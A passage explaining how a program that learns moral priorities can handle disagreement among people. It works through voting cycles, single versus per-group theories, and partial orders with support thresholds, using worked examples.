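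Data sets can hide such disagreement. Alizadeh and colleagues report that ETHICS, a large collection of moral scenarios, excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which, for example, four of five people agreed. High accuracy on these items is weak evidence of how a system handles disputed ones.

### Three consistent people with no common ranking

Some disagreements have no majority solution. Suppose three people rank promises, safety and fairness:

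| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | promise | safety | fairness |
| Sam | safety | fairness | promise |
| Lucy | fairness | promise | safety |

Noor and Lucy put promises above safety, Noor and Sam put safety above fairness, and Sam and Lucy put fairness above promises. Each majority is two to one, but together they form a cycle. None of the three has contradicted themselves, unlike the car buyers who gave intransitive answers.

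The learner could choose the single ranking with the fewest errors on the nine individual comparisons, three from each person. Three rankings tie for best with five matches each, and they are Noor's, Sam's and Lucy's own. The "majority theory" therefore matches all three of one person's comparisons but only one of three from each of the others. An arbitrary tie-break decides whose ranking is chosen.

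A single theory is still reasonable when most disagreements come from carelessness or when every case needs an answer. It is also quicker to read than several. But a person who sees only the final ranking can't tell that most of the group rejected part of it, so the program should print the number of people for and against each priority.

Another option is to learn a separate theory for each person or group. Here three theories match all nine comparisons, and readers can see where they differ. But each theory needs its own data. By the earlier formula, learning a strict ranking of ten defaults takes about 362 random cases, so three groups would need more than 1,000. Someone would also have to decide who belongs to which group, and people within a group can still disagree. If Noor, Sam and Lucy run a care home together, they will still need a way to decide what to do with the next resident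 when their theories disagree.

The program could instead learn a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. In this example, a partial order that included only the priorities everyone accepts would be empty. It would summarize their agreement accurately but settle no conflicts. If all three people also ranked convenience last, the partial order would contain three priorities, each placing one of the other values above convenience. The program could then decide conflicts with convenience and ask people about the rest.

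Requiring unanimity lets one person block any priority. The threshold can be lower, but if it is too low, the accepted priorities can form a cycle. A person with a consistent ranking can accept at most two of the three priorities in a three-way cycle, so the average support for the three is at most two-thirds. Requiring more than two-thirds support for each priority therefore rules out such cycles. By the same argument, ruling out every possible cycle among ten values requires more than 90% support.

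Even a high threshold can lead to a conclusion that most people reject. Suppose ten people have these rankings:

- four put promises first, then safety, then fairness
- three put fairness first, then promises, then safety
- three put safety first, then fairness, then promises

Seven of the ten people put promises above safety, and seven put safety above fairness. Both priorities pass the two-thirds threshold, and together they imply that promises outrank fairness. But six of the ten put fairness above promises. A program that uses a partial order should therefore check the support for the priorities it infers as well as those it learned directly.

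Before choosing any of these options, the people involved should find out what they disagree about. Two judges may agree on how to rank safety against promises but disagree about whether a particular secret puts someone in danger, which more information could settle. If they agree on the danger and still reach different verdicts, the program should show them the disputed priority and the cases it affects, and let them decide who has the authority to settle it.
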